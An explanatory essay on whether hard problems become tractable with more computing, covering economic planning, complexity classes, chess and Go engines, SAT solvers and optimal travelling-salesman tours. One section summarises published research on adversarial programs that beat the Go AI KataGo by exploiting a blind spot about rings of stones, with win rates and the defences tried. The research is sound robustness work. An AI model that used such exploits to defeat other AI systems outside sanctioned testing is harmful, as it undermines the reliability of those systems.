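# Do hard problems become tractable once computers work on them, and does capability improve smoothly?

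## The assumption, and what it means for a problem to be hard

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of its input. A problem is tractable if people can solve it with the time and memory available in practice. People outside the field often assume that a hard problem becomes ordinary engineering once someone applies enough computing power to it. They also often assume that machines' abilities improve steadily, so that anyone can extend the trend to predict which problems machines will solve next.

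The Polish economist Oskar Lange stated the first assumption plainly in a short 1967 essay, *The Computer and the Market*. In the 1930s, economists had argued over whether a socialist state could set rational prices. In theory, the right prices were the solution to a system of simultaneous equations, but Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could in practice solve thousands of such equations at once. Lange answered at the time that planners could approach the solution by trial and error, raising a price wherever demand exceeded supply and lowering it where supply exceeded demand. Thirty years later, he thought computers had made even this unnecessary. His reply to Hayek and Robbins would now be "so what's the trouble?", since an electronic computer would deliver the solution "in less than a second". He now regarded the market as a computing device from before the electronic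 age.

Lange did concede that some economic processes involve so many commodities, or equations of such a type, that no computer can handle them, and he would keep the market for those. His argument depends on where that limit falls, but he didn't estimate it.

### A thousand years for one plan

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, supplied an estimate. He started from linear programming, the method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed for industrial planning. The planner chooses the quantities of n products so as to make a weighted sum of them as large as possible, without breaking any of m constraints on resources and technology, and all the relations involved are linear (twice the output takes twice the inputs). The best guarantee Shalizi could cite for solving such a problem was a number of arithmetic steps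 proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

where ε is the error that the planner will tolerate. If the constraints grow in step with the products, the total grows like n^3.5.

The economist Alec Nove estimated that the Soviet Union had 12 million distinct products in 1983, counting particular types of ball bearing separately. Good commercial software in 2012 could solve a linear program of about that size in a few minutes on a desktop machine, and Shalizi generously assumed one second. That speed would support Lange, but a plan also has to distinguish a winter coat in Smolensk from the same coat in Moscow, or it will leave out transport and the coats will end up in the wrong place. With only a thousand locations, 12 million variables become 12 billion. Since solution time grows as n^3.5, a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long, and one second becomes roughly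 a thousand years.

The obvious ways to make the problem easier do not help much. Accepting a rougher plan saves almost no computing time, because the tolerated error enters the formula only through a logarithm. Dividing the economy into independent pieces would save a lot, but is not possible because every piece draws on the same supply of labour. Faster computers do help, but a speedup of 30 billion times takes about 35 doublings, or half a century at the historical pace. Real production also has fixed costs. For example, a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs fuel and a crew however little it carries. Linear programming cannot handle such costs, and there is no general-purpose fast algorithm for problems that include them.

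Some readers answered that the computer scientist Paul Cockshott had already shown planning to be tractable. If each product needs only a few inputs, Cockshott's method solves the equations in time proportional to n. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, accepted the mathematics but denied that it addressed the same problem. Cockshott's equations add up the resources a plan requires once someone has decided what to make and how. Choosing among the products and methods is the computationally demanding part.

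Shalizi seems right about that, but the thousand-year estimate depends on using the algorithms of 2012 on inputs without any helpful structure. It is also very sensitive to the exponent. If the running time grew as n^2.5 instead of n^3.5, the same plan would take about a year. If it grew in proportion to n, the plan would take about 17 minutes, though Shalizi saw no good reason to expect a linear-time algorithm. Still, expectations in linear programming have changed a lot. The mathematician Martin Grötschel described a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003.

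Shalizi thought the trouble with planning was "scale, not principle; complexity, not computability", and he expected it to work over wider domains as computers improved. He also listed obstacles that no computer can remove. Managers lie to planners about what their factories can do, and somebody has to decide how many towels are worth one coat before there is anything to maximise.

### What the assumption contains

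Lange's "less than a second" combines three claims that can fail separately: that some algorithm solves the problem, that a fast one does, and that a person or machine will find it.

Nobody doubted that an algorithm for planning an economy exists, and Lange and Shalizi disagree only about how fast it can run. An algorithm can count as fast in theory and still be too slow to use on any real computer. For example, theorists class linear programming as tractable, but by Shalizi's formula, computing the plan this way takes a thousand years.

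Even if a program that solves a problem exists, finding it may be hard. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson passes on a speculation by the mathematician Gil Kalai that an efficient program that converses like a human being might exist, but that finding it might take an impossible amount of computing. Developers have since found programs that converse very well, so the optimists were right about this example, but the gap between existing and being within reach remains for other problems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds a modern view related to Lange's that bears directly on this gap. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he still believes what he named in 2017 "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", roughly that the amount of computing matters far more than cleverness of method.

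The claim that capability improves smoothly is separate from the claim that hard problems become tractable. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that behind the swings of public opinion there has been "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities", and added that its continuation is not certain. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, based the forecast on scaling laws, the observed pattern that AI systems improve as their developers add computing power. Someone could accept all of this and still think that certain problems will never become tractable. It is also possible to believe that every problem will eventually become tractable, but that progress will come in unpredictable jumps.

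### How running times grow

Theorists measure running time in steps rather than seconds, and study how it grows with the size of the input, n. A polynomial-time algorithm has a running time bounded by a fixed power of n. For example, the school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. The running time of an exponential-time algorithm is multiplied by a constant factor each time n grows by one. Trying every setting of n on-off switches takes 2ⁿ steps, because each extra switch doubles the number of settings.

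A machine that performs a billion steps a second completes about 2⁵⁰ steps in 13 days, enough to search all the settings of 50 on-off switches. Doubling the computing lets it search 51 switches, and multiplying the computing by a million, which is about twenty doublings, lets it search 70. With a method that takes n² steps for an input of size n, the original machine could handle an input of about 33 million units in the same 13 days. A million times the computing would raise that to 33 billion, a thousand times more.

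| Steps needed | Gain from twice the computing | Gain from a million times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| n | inputs 2 times larger | inputs 1,000,000 times larger |
| n² | inputs 1.4 times larger | inputs 1,000 times larger |
| n^3.5 (Shalizi's planning problem) | inputs 1.2 times larger | inputs about 50 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | 1 more variable | about 20 more variables |

The bottom row also shows that steady progress doesn't necessarily make a problem tractable. If computing power doubles every two years, the largest search that a 2ⁿ method can finish grows by exactly one variable every two years. This progress is smooth, but it leaves a problem with a thousand variables far out of reach. Aaronson remarks that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer gets through 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. A different algorithm could change that, and someone might find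 one at any time.

Theorists conventionally call a problem tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time. The convention is asymptotic, meaning it describes behaviour as inputs grow without limit, which may have no bearing on inputs of realistic size. Aaronson gives the standard objection by comparing an algorithm that takes n^10000 steps with one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ. The polynomial algorithm is hopelessly slow, and the exponential one takes fewer steps on every input size from 2 to roughly 30 trillion. Such algorithms seldom turn up, and the convention has matched practice often enough for theorists to be comfortable with it, though nobody has fully explained why it has.

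### Checking, finding and proving

Many problems have solutions that are quick to check even when they are slow to find. A completed Sudoku, for example, is easier to check than to produce. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial". The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

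A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest tour through a list of cities is NP-hard. A problem that is NP-hard and also in NP is called NP-complete. Sudoku, generalized to grids of any size, is an example. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), gives another, which is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups of 300. There are tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, and either all of them have fast methods or none do.

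Whether P equals NP is an open question, though most theorists believe they differ. Fortnow points out that the answer might settle less than people expect. An algorithm that showed they were equal could be too slow for anyone to run, and everyday software could still work well on the inputs people care about even if they differ.

Lange's equations are hard in a similar way. Aaronson reports that finding market-clearing prices in the standard mathematical model of a whole economy is, in general, about as close to NP-complete as a problem can be when a solution always exists. In that form it is worse than Shalizi's linear program, because nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for it. Aaronson acknowledges that one can debate how often this hardness arises in practice.

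That debate depends on the difference between the worst case, meaning the most difficult input of a given size, and the typical case, meaning the inputs that actually arise. Deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match is NP-complete. For a map of Europe, the answer is quickly seen to be no, because Luxembourg, Belgium, France and Germany all border one another and so need four colours. Claims about the worst case concern maps with no such obvious obstacle. Theorists also study average inputs, and nearly all believe that some NP problems are hard even on average, though this is also unproved.

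Proofs that a problem is hard are much rarer than failures to solve it. A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm of a stated kind needs at least a certain number of steps. For example, finding the largest of n numbers by comparing them in pairs takes at least n − 1 comparisons, because each of the other numbers must turn out smaller in at least one comparison. For most problems of practical interest, nobody has a lower bound anywhere near the running time of the best known algorithm. Researchers instead start from a hardness hypothesis, an unproved assumption that some problem has no faster algorithm, and derive the hardness of other problems from it. One such hypothesis is that no ordinary computer can factor large numbers in polynomial time. Multiplying 25,253 by 27,277 to get 688,826,081 is easy, but people assume that recovering the factors from the product is hard when the numbers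 are large. A hardness hypothesis may be false, in which case the results derived from it lose their support.

An undecidable problem is one that no algorithm can answer correctly for every input, however long it runs. The computer scientist Jie Wang, writing in Fortune, describes one that the logician Hao Wang formulated in 1961. The task is to decide whether copies of a given set of dominoes can cover an endless grid with all the touching ends matching. The answer is obvious for some sets, but there is a proof that no single procedure works for all of them, so a better algorithm or a bigger machine will not change that.

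Much of the recent evidence in this area comes in proofs too long for anyone to read comfortably, but a program called Lean can check each step of a proof written in its formal language. A Lean proof that two even numbers add up to an even number passes only if every line follows from the definitions and earlier lines. The same procedure works for enormous proofs. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a proof of a famous conjecture about prime numbers that Anthropic's models produced, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. He considers such certification well beyond what a mathematics journal would demand. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the theorem that people had in mind. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries about this much more than about bugs in Lean itself. But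 comparing the two statements is a far smaller job for a human reader than going through the proof.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Most of this vocabulary deals with a single source of difficulty, too many possibilities. Go, chess, delivery routes and large logic formulas are hard because each extra move, stop or variable multiplies the number of cases, and progress comes from finding ways to avoid examining most of them. The halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop, is hard for a different reason. No algorithm can solve it for every program, so there is none to speed up.

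Other problems are hard for reasons besides the number of steps a computer needs to solve them. Weather forecasters have equations and computers that can run them, but their measurements have gaps and errors, and the errors grow as the forecast reaches further ahead. Medical problems often require an experiment. A program can propose a molecule in an afternoon, but doctors must then give it to patients and wait, sometimes for years, to find out what it does.

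## Chess and Go: beating every human without solving the game

Computers now play chess and Go better than any person, but nobody knows the result of perfect play in either game. Solving a game means establishing that result, which is whether one player can force a win or each can force at least a draw. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, distinguish superhuman play, which beats people and other strong opponents, from perfect play, which means choosing a best move in every legal position.

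In checkers, a computer program won the world title 13 years before the game was solved. The program, Chinook, lost to the champion Marion Tinsley in 1992, and Tinsley had to withdraw from the rematch in 1994, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers Solved* (2007). Chinook took the title that year, but it still relied on rules of thumb to estimate the best move, according to Science News. Its author, Jonathan Schaeffer, had begun trying to solve the game in 1989, an effort that Schaeffer (2007) later called naïve given the computers of the time. *Checker is solved* (Schaeffer et al., 2007) announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »* (Dornbusch, 2026) reported Musk's prediction, in September 2026, that computers will completely solve chess too.

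### How large the games are

| Game | Legal positions | Result of perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | draw |
| Chess | about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ | unknown |
| Go (19 by 19) | about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ | unknown |

The chess figure is an estimate by the computer scientist John Tromp, in *John's Chess Playground*. The forum thread *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44* describes the method, which was to draw two million arrangements at random from a set of 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ that includes every legal position, and check how many were legal. About 5.5% were, which gives the total to within 1%. Tromp completed an exact count for Go on 20 January 2016, according to MathWorld.

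A computer that examined a billion billion chess positions every second would need about a billion times the age of the universe to get through them all. But a proof can skip most positions. To show that a player can always draw, a proof needs only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. To solve checkers, Schaeffer's group also built a table with the exact result of every position that has ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the opening until the lines of play reached the table. The table held 39 trillion positions, fewer than one in ten million of all checkers positions.

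If a chess proof could skip the same share of positions as the checkers proof, it would still take about 10²⁴ times as much work, or 80 doublings of computing power. At the pace Shalizi assumed for economic planning, that would take more than a century. The true figure could be lower, because most chess positions may not matter to a proof. The mathematician Daniel Gourion showed that fewer than 4 × 10³⁷ chess diagrams have no promoted pawns, so nearly all legal positions contain promoted pieces, often in combinations that no sensible game would produce. A proof that rarely had to consider promotions might need only 56 doublings. The Japanese researcher Hiroki Takizawa reported in 2023 that Othello, a larger game than checkers with roughly 10²⁸ positions, is also a draw. Nobody has disproved Musk's claim, but faster computers alone will not be enough to prove it any time soon. Go has more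 than 10¹²⁵ times as many positions as chess, and researchers have solved it only on very small boards, such as 5 by 5.

### Searching less and judging better

A traditional chess program chooses a move by building a game tree of its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. It can't follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores each position with a formula called an evaluation function. Then it works backwards, assuming each side will pick the move with the best score for itself. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking ten moves ahead, five by each side, means scoring 35¹⁰ positions, or nearly 3 million billion.

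Pruning removes most of these positions. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, and now considers a second move. The first reply it examines captures its queen for nothing. It can drop the second move at once, because the opponent's other replies can't make it better than the first move. Alpha-beta pruning, as this technique is called, gives the same answer as the full search. If the program looks at the best moves first, it only has to score about 100 million positions, close to the square root of the original number.

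IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997. It searched up to 200 million positions a second on special-purpose chips. At that speed, ideal pruning would cut the full ten-move search from more than five months to half a second. Its evaluation function, which engineers and grandmasters had tuned largely by hand, combined thousands of features, such as king safety.

The same method failed in Go. A Go position allows about 250 moves, so even with ideal pruning, a ten-move search would have taken Deep Blue almost three hours. The bigger problem was that nobody could write a good evaluation function. Counting the pieces gives a rough score in chess, but Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may stay unclear for another hundred moves. In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree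 search, which doesn't need an evaluation function. The program plays many quick, partly random games from a position to the end and counts the wins, playing more games from the moves that have done well so far.

AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, combined this search with two neural networks. One proposed promising moves, and the other estimated the chance of winning from a given position. DeepMind trained them on human games and then on games that AlphaGo played against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, was given only the rules and started by playing at random. During training, its network guided a search, which usually found a better move than the network would have picked by itself. The network then learned to imitate the search's choices and to predict the winner, which improved the next search. DeepMind used the same method for Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess).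 In chess, AlphaZero was much stronger than Deep Blue while examining only about 60,000 positions a second, thousands of times fewer, with most of its computing done in training before the game.

Few experts expected a computer to beat a top Go player so soon. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat people at Go. Around the same time Tromp, a strong amateur player, bet that no program would beat him by the end of 2010. He won the bet, and the ChessProgramming.org page *John Tromp* lists a report of his 4–0 victory. In 2014 Coulom told Wired that beating a top professional on even terms might take another ten years. Less than two years later, in March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

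Coulom's guess was reasonable when he made it, since the best programs still needed a head start of about four stones against professionals. Playing strength rises fairly regularly with computing power, but he could not account for a learned evaluation function that nobody had built yet.

### Why a proof of hardness did not prevent this

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess on an n-by-n board needs exponential time, and in 1983 J. M. Robson proved the same for Go under one common version of its rules. The problem in each case is to decide, for any position on a board of any size, whether the player to move can force a win. Every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time can be translated into this one, so a polynomial-time method for either game would give one for all of them. Some of those problems provably have no such method, so neither game has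 one. This result is stronger than NP-hardness because it doesn't depend on the unproved belief that P and NP differ.

The theorem has no bearing on ordinary chess, though, because it concerns how the work grows as the board grows, and a real chessboard is always 8 by 8. Robson proved in 1984 that n-by-n checkers also needs exponential time, but Schaeffer's group still solved the standard game.

The theorem is also about the worst case. These proofs use positions in which the pieces are arranged to simulate a computer, and players never meet anything like them. The proof for chess relies on games that can last for exponentially many moves. Nobody has proved that the problem needs more than polynomial time if a rule caps the length of the game at a fixed power of n.

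Finally, the theorem applies only to methods that are always right. A program can become world champion just by making fewer serious mistakes than its opponents.

### How many mistakes remain

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes how Lee won his only game against AlphaGo, the fourth, when the program made an error after his unexpected 78th move. Nobody can count all the mistakes in a game of Go, because nobody knows the perfect moves. Kong and colleagues therefore trained AlphaZero-style programs on two smaller games for which perfect solvers exist.

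In Connect Four, their program made at least one mistake in each of its 60 test games and chose a best move 78.5% of the time. The solver ranks faster wins above slower ones, so some of these mistakes may only have delayed a victory. But in one game that Kong and colleagues traced, the position changed repeatedly between won, drawn and lost.

The other game was Chomp. Players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. The first player can always win. If the second player had a winning reply to the removal of just the bottom-right corner, the first player could have made that same move at the start, because every move also removes that corner. This proof doesn't identify the winning move. On boards of 9 by 10 and 10 by 11, the program made a losing first move in every test game,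 though it played perfectly in traced games on square boards, where the winning strategy is simple. When Kong and colleagues added the solver's best moves to the training, the program played perfectly in all 60 full games on the larger board. It still made mistakes in every game of Connect Four.

### The KataGo tests

No solver exists for full-size Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, instead trained an adversary program to find mistakes made by KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. The adversary played many games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

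The first adversary won by getting KataGo, playing without any search, to pass too early and lose under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues closed this loophole and trained a second adversary, which won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits (positions examined per move). At that setting, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Even at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

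The adversary loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program without a computer's help. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

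A program can train against itself without discovering this weakness, because both sides share it. If neither recognises that a ring of stones is in danger, neither tries to capture it, and the program never loses a training game because of the error.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. This stopped the original adversary almost completely, but the adversary began winning again after more training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then attacked later versions of KataGo and two programs they had built to resist such attacks. One had been through nine rounds of attack and defence, and the other used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's.

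| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row has a different adversary, so the rates don't show a trend in how vulnerable KataGo was. The defences did make attacks require more computation. One new adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round program at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any particular attack but could not stop the next variation, though people find all the variations about equally easy to handle. They suspect that self-play is the cause. KataGo's developer wrote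 in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that the repair is slow because the network first learns to recognise the danger shortly before the capture, and needs many more rounds of training to recognise it in earlier positions.

KataGo's volunteers are still training it, and released a very strong new network in April 2026. The published attacks appear to cover versions only up to May 2024, so it is unclear whether the newest networks have the same weakness.

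In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* presented the win as a first. He does not seem to have used the ring attack. According to the Chinese news site Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), the two stones put him 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He avoided fights, held on to his territory and won that game by 11.5 points. Few people had expected him to win the match even with the head start, so KataGo is probably still far ahead of any human on even terms.

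## Logic formulas and delivery routes: hard in the worst case, often solved in practice

For problems involving logic formulas and delivery routes, programs often find the best answer and prove that it is best, even though both kinds of problem are NP-hard. Chess programs beat the best human players without proving that their moves are best.

The logic problem is satisfiability, or SAT. A formula contains variables that can each be true or false, and the task is to decide whether any setting of the variables makes the whole formula true. Solvers usually work with a list of clauses. Each clause offers some alternatives, at least one of which must hold. In 3-SAT every clause has three alternatives, as in this formula with three variables:

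(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c) and (a or not b or not c)

Making a true and b false satisfies all three clauses, whatever c is. Three variables have eight possible settings, and each of these clauses excludes exactly one of them. The first clause excludes the setting in which every variable is false. The remaining five settings are all solutions. A formula with all eight possible clauses would have no solutions.

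The routing problem is the travelling salesman problem, which means finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Its yes-or-no version, deciding whether any round trip is shorter than a given length, is NP-complete, and so is 3-SAT.

### Why SAT can stand for every problem in NP

Stephen Cook in 1971, and Leonid Levin independently in the Soviet Union, proved that a computer can quickly rewrite any problem in NP as a SAT formula. Take Sudoku. A simple program can check a completed grid, and the Cook–Levin theorem turns a run of that program into a formula:

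1. Create a variable for every bit of the computer's memory at every step of the check.
2. Add clauses that make the starting bits match the printed puzzle, but leave free the bits that hold the player's answers.
3. Add clauses that make every bit follow correctly from the bits at the previous step. These clauses are short, because in a simple enough computer each bit depends on only a few others.
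4. Add a clause that requires the check to end in "correct".

Any setting that satisfies this formula describes a successful check, so the free bits contain a solution to the puzzle. If no setting satisfies it, the puzzle has no solution. A check that takes T steps uses at most about T bits of memory, so the formula needs about T² variables. A fast method for SAT would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP.

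Longer clauses don't make SAT harder than 3-SAT, because helper variables can split them into clauses of three. For example, "a or b or c or d" becomes "a or b or z" and "not z or c or d". The trick can't shorten clauses to two alternatives, and the version of SAT with two alternatives per clause is easy. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, a 2026 paper, describes an algorithm that solves this version in time proportional to the formula's length.

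### A solver at work

A recent algorithm solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time, but no computer can use it. Practical solvers mostly rely on clause learning, a method that João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996. Suppose a formula has five variables and these four clauses:

1. not A or not C or D
2. not A or not D or E
3. not D or not E
4. B or C or D

The solver guesses that A is true. Every clause still has at least two alternatives open, so no other value is forced yet. It guesses that B is true, and then C. That leaves only one alternative in clause 1, so D must be true. Clause 2 then forces E to be true. But clause 3 doesn't allow D and E to be true together, so there is a conflict.

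A simpler program would undo its last guess, set C to false and continue. A clause-learning solver first works out what caused the conflict. Clause 3 failed because D and E were both true, and E was true only because A and D were. So A and D can never both be true. The solver adds this as a fifth clause, "not A or not D". It then undoes its guesses about C and B, leaving only A set. The new clause makes D false, clause 1 makes C false, and clause 4 makes B true. Every clause now holds, and E can take either value.

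The learned clause excluded 8 of the 32 possible settings at once. In a formula with a million variables, a clause of the same length would still exclude a quarter of all settings. Solvers also restart often, keeping the learned clauses, and try to guess values for the variables most involved in recent conflicts. If a formula has no solution, the learned clauses eventually contradict one another, and the list of them serves as a proof that none exists. According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, the main track of the yearly contest between solvers requires a checkable certificate for every answer, whether yes or no.

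### What solvers can and cannot do

Chip designers use SAT to check whether a new circuit does the same job as an old one. The formula has a solution only if some input makes the two circuits give different outputs, so the designers hope it has none. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) reports that modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables and clauses, and that formulas from real problems tend to be much easier than random ones. People build circuits and software out of small, repeated parts, which probably lets short learned clauses rule out many possible solutions, but nobody has fully explained why real formulas are easier.

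Mathematicians use the same programs. In the 1980s Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could say whether it's possible to colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. This question translates directly into 3-SAT. Each number gets a variable that is true for red, and each triple gets two clauses, one requiring at least one red number and one requiring at least one blue. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. Although there are 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the longer list, they divided the problem into about a million cases, and 800 processor cores ruled out all of them in two days, producing a 200-terabyte proof.

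Such searches can still stop far short of a full answer. One open problem is to find the size of the smallest network that needs four colours when linked points must differ in colour and no loop has fewer than six links. The size was known to be between 26 and 66 points, and *Improved bounds for the smallest 4-chromatic graph of girth six* (Rampone, 2026) narrowed the range to between 29 and 64. An exhaustive SAT search raised the lower bound, and an explicit network lowered the upper one.

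Solvers also fail on some problems that a child could answer. The pigeonhole principle holds that 16 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 15 holes. Written as a formula, this takes just 240 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, but a plain clause-learning solver typically can't finish it in any reasonable time. Such a solver learns only by combining clauses, as it did with clauses 2 and 3 in the example above. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of any pigeonhole proof built this way grows exponentially with the number of holes.

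A person avoids the difficulty by counting, or by noticing that the pigeons are interchangeable. A program called a symmetry breaker can similarly find interchangeable variables and add clauses so that the solver examines only one arrangement from each group of equivalent ones. According to the German university KIT (2026), the program that won the main track of the 2026 SAT Competition combined a symmetry breaker called satsuma with the clause-learning solver Kissat.

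Random formulas have no such pattern to exploit. A random 3-SAT formula with few clauses per variable almost always has a solution that is easy to find. With many clauses per variable, it almost never has a solution, and a solver finds a contradiction fairly soon. The hardest formulas are in between, at about 4.27 clauses per variable, where a clause-learning solver can fail on a formula with a few hundred variables. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random formulas without a solution almost always need exponentially long proofs of the kind these solvers produce.

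Even on the competition's mixture of formulas, much more computing helped only modestly. The 2026 main-track winner ran on one core for up to 5,000 seconds per formula and solved 276. The winner of the track for 800-core machines had up to 200 seconds per formula, or 32 times as much processor time, and solved 301, apparently from the same set. It found its answers much sooner, but neither program could solve most of the remaining formulas.

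Better methods can bring larger gains, though often only for one type of formula. Solvers must delete most of the clauses they learn or they run out of memory. *Rethinking Clause Management for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2026) tested a new rule for choosing which clauses to keep. The rule improved Kissat's average time score by roughly 40% on complex arithmetic circuits, but by only 4.7% on a general set of competition formulas. Programmers now also use language models to look for improvements, and a solver that came out of such work won the 2025 competition.

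### The largest routes with a proof

The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* presents a tour of 81,998 stops, with a proof that no other order would save even a second of the estimated walking time. The number of possible tours is about 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes, far too many to check one by one. The Washington Post once reported that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route through just 22 cities, which is about right for a program that checks every tour at a billion per second.

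The method dates from 1954, when George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson used linear programming to find the shortest tour of 49 US cities. It first assigns each road a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means the tour uses the road, 0 means it doesn't, and a fraction leaves this undecided. The numbers at each city must add up to two, one for arriving and one for leaving. Linear programming then finds the numbers that give the smallest total distance. Every real tour also obeys this rule, so no tour can be shorter than that total.

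At first the minimum total is too low to be useful. If the cities form two distant clusters, for example, the shortest answer may be a separate loop around each. The program then adds a rule that the roads between the clusters must add up to at least two, and solves the problem again. Each such rule, called a cutting plane, can raise the minimum. When new rules stop helping much, the program picks a road and divides the tours into those that use it and those that don't. It can discard either group once the minimum for that group reaches the length of a tour it has already found.

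Finding the shortest Korean tour was much easier than proving it was the shortest. Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University has a program that repeatedly improves a tour by exchanging some of its roads for others. An hour after he received the data in December 2024, he had a tour within 0.1% of the shortest possible length. He had a shortest tour the next day, but nobody knew it was the shortest until the proof was complete, about two months later.

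University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* compares the work with that on four earlier tours, counting processor time as if a single core had done everything:

| Tour | Solved | Subproblems searched | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years |
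| 40,426 Japanese shops | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years |
| 81,998 South Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years |

The Korean tour has 65% more stops than the British one, but took less than a fifth of the processor time. On the Korean tour, the team spent longer looking for good cutting planes and compared 16 ways of dividing the tours before each split. They don't know how much of the improvement was luck, because the computation takes too long to repeat on many examples.

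The overall record is slightly larger and much older. University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes a chip-design problem that the same software, Concorde, solved in 2006. The record had grown from 49 cities in 1954 to only 318 in 1980, then reached 13,509 in 1998 and 85,900 in 2006. It doesn't seem to have been broken since. For a tour of 1.9 million places around the world, Concorde has proved that Helsgaun's best route is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest one, but nobody has proved that any route is the shortest.

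The worst case is still hard. A list of n cities has about 2ⁿ possible clusters, each with its own rule, and Concorde works well because it usually needs only a tiny share of those rules. *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints* (Vercesi and Buchanan, 2026) presents maps for which the number of rules needed grows exponentially with the number of cities. Some are ordinary sets of points on a flat surface with straight-line distances. Concorde's running time on them also grows exponentially.

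### Settling for a good answer

Someone planning deliveries may not need the shortest route. Helsgaun's program usually finds one very close to it, but isn't guaranteed to. An approximation algorithm has a guaranteed limit on how much longer than the shortest its route can be, whatever the input.

For example, a method from 1976 always finds a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, provided that a detour through a third city never shortens a trip. It starts with the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities. This network can't be longer than the shortest tour, because removing one road from a tour leaves all the cities connected. The method then takes the cities with an odd number of roads in the network and joins them in pairs using as little road as possible, which adds at most half the length of the shortest tour. Together, these roads form a closed route through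 every city, and skipping repeat visits can't make it longer.

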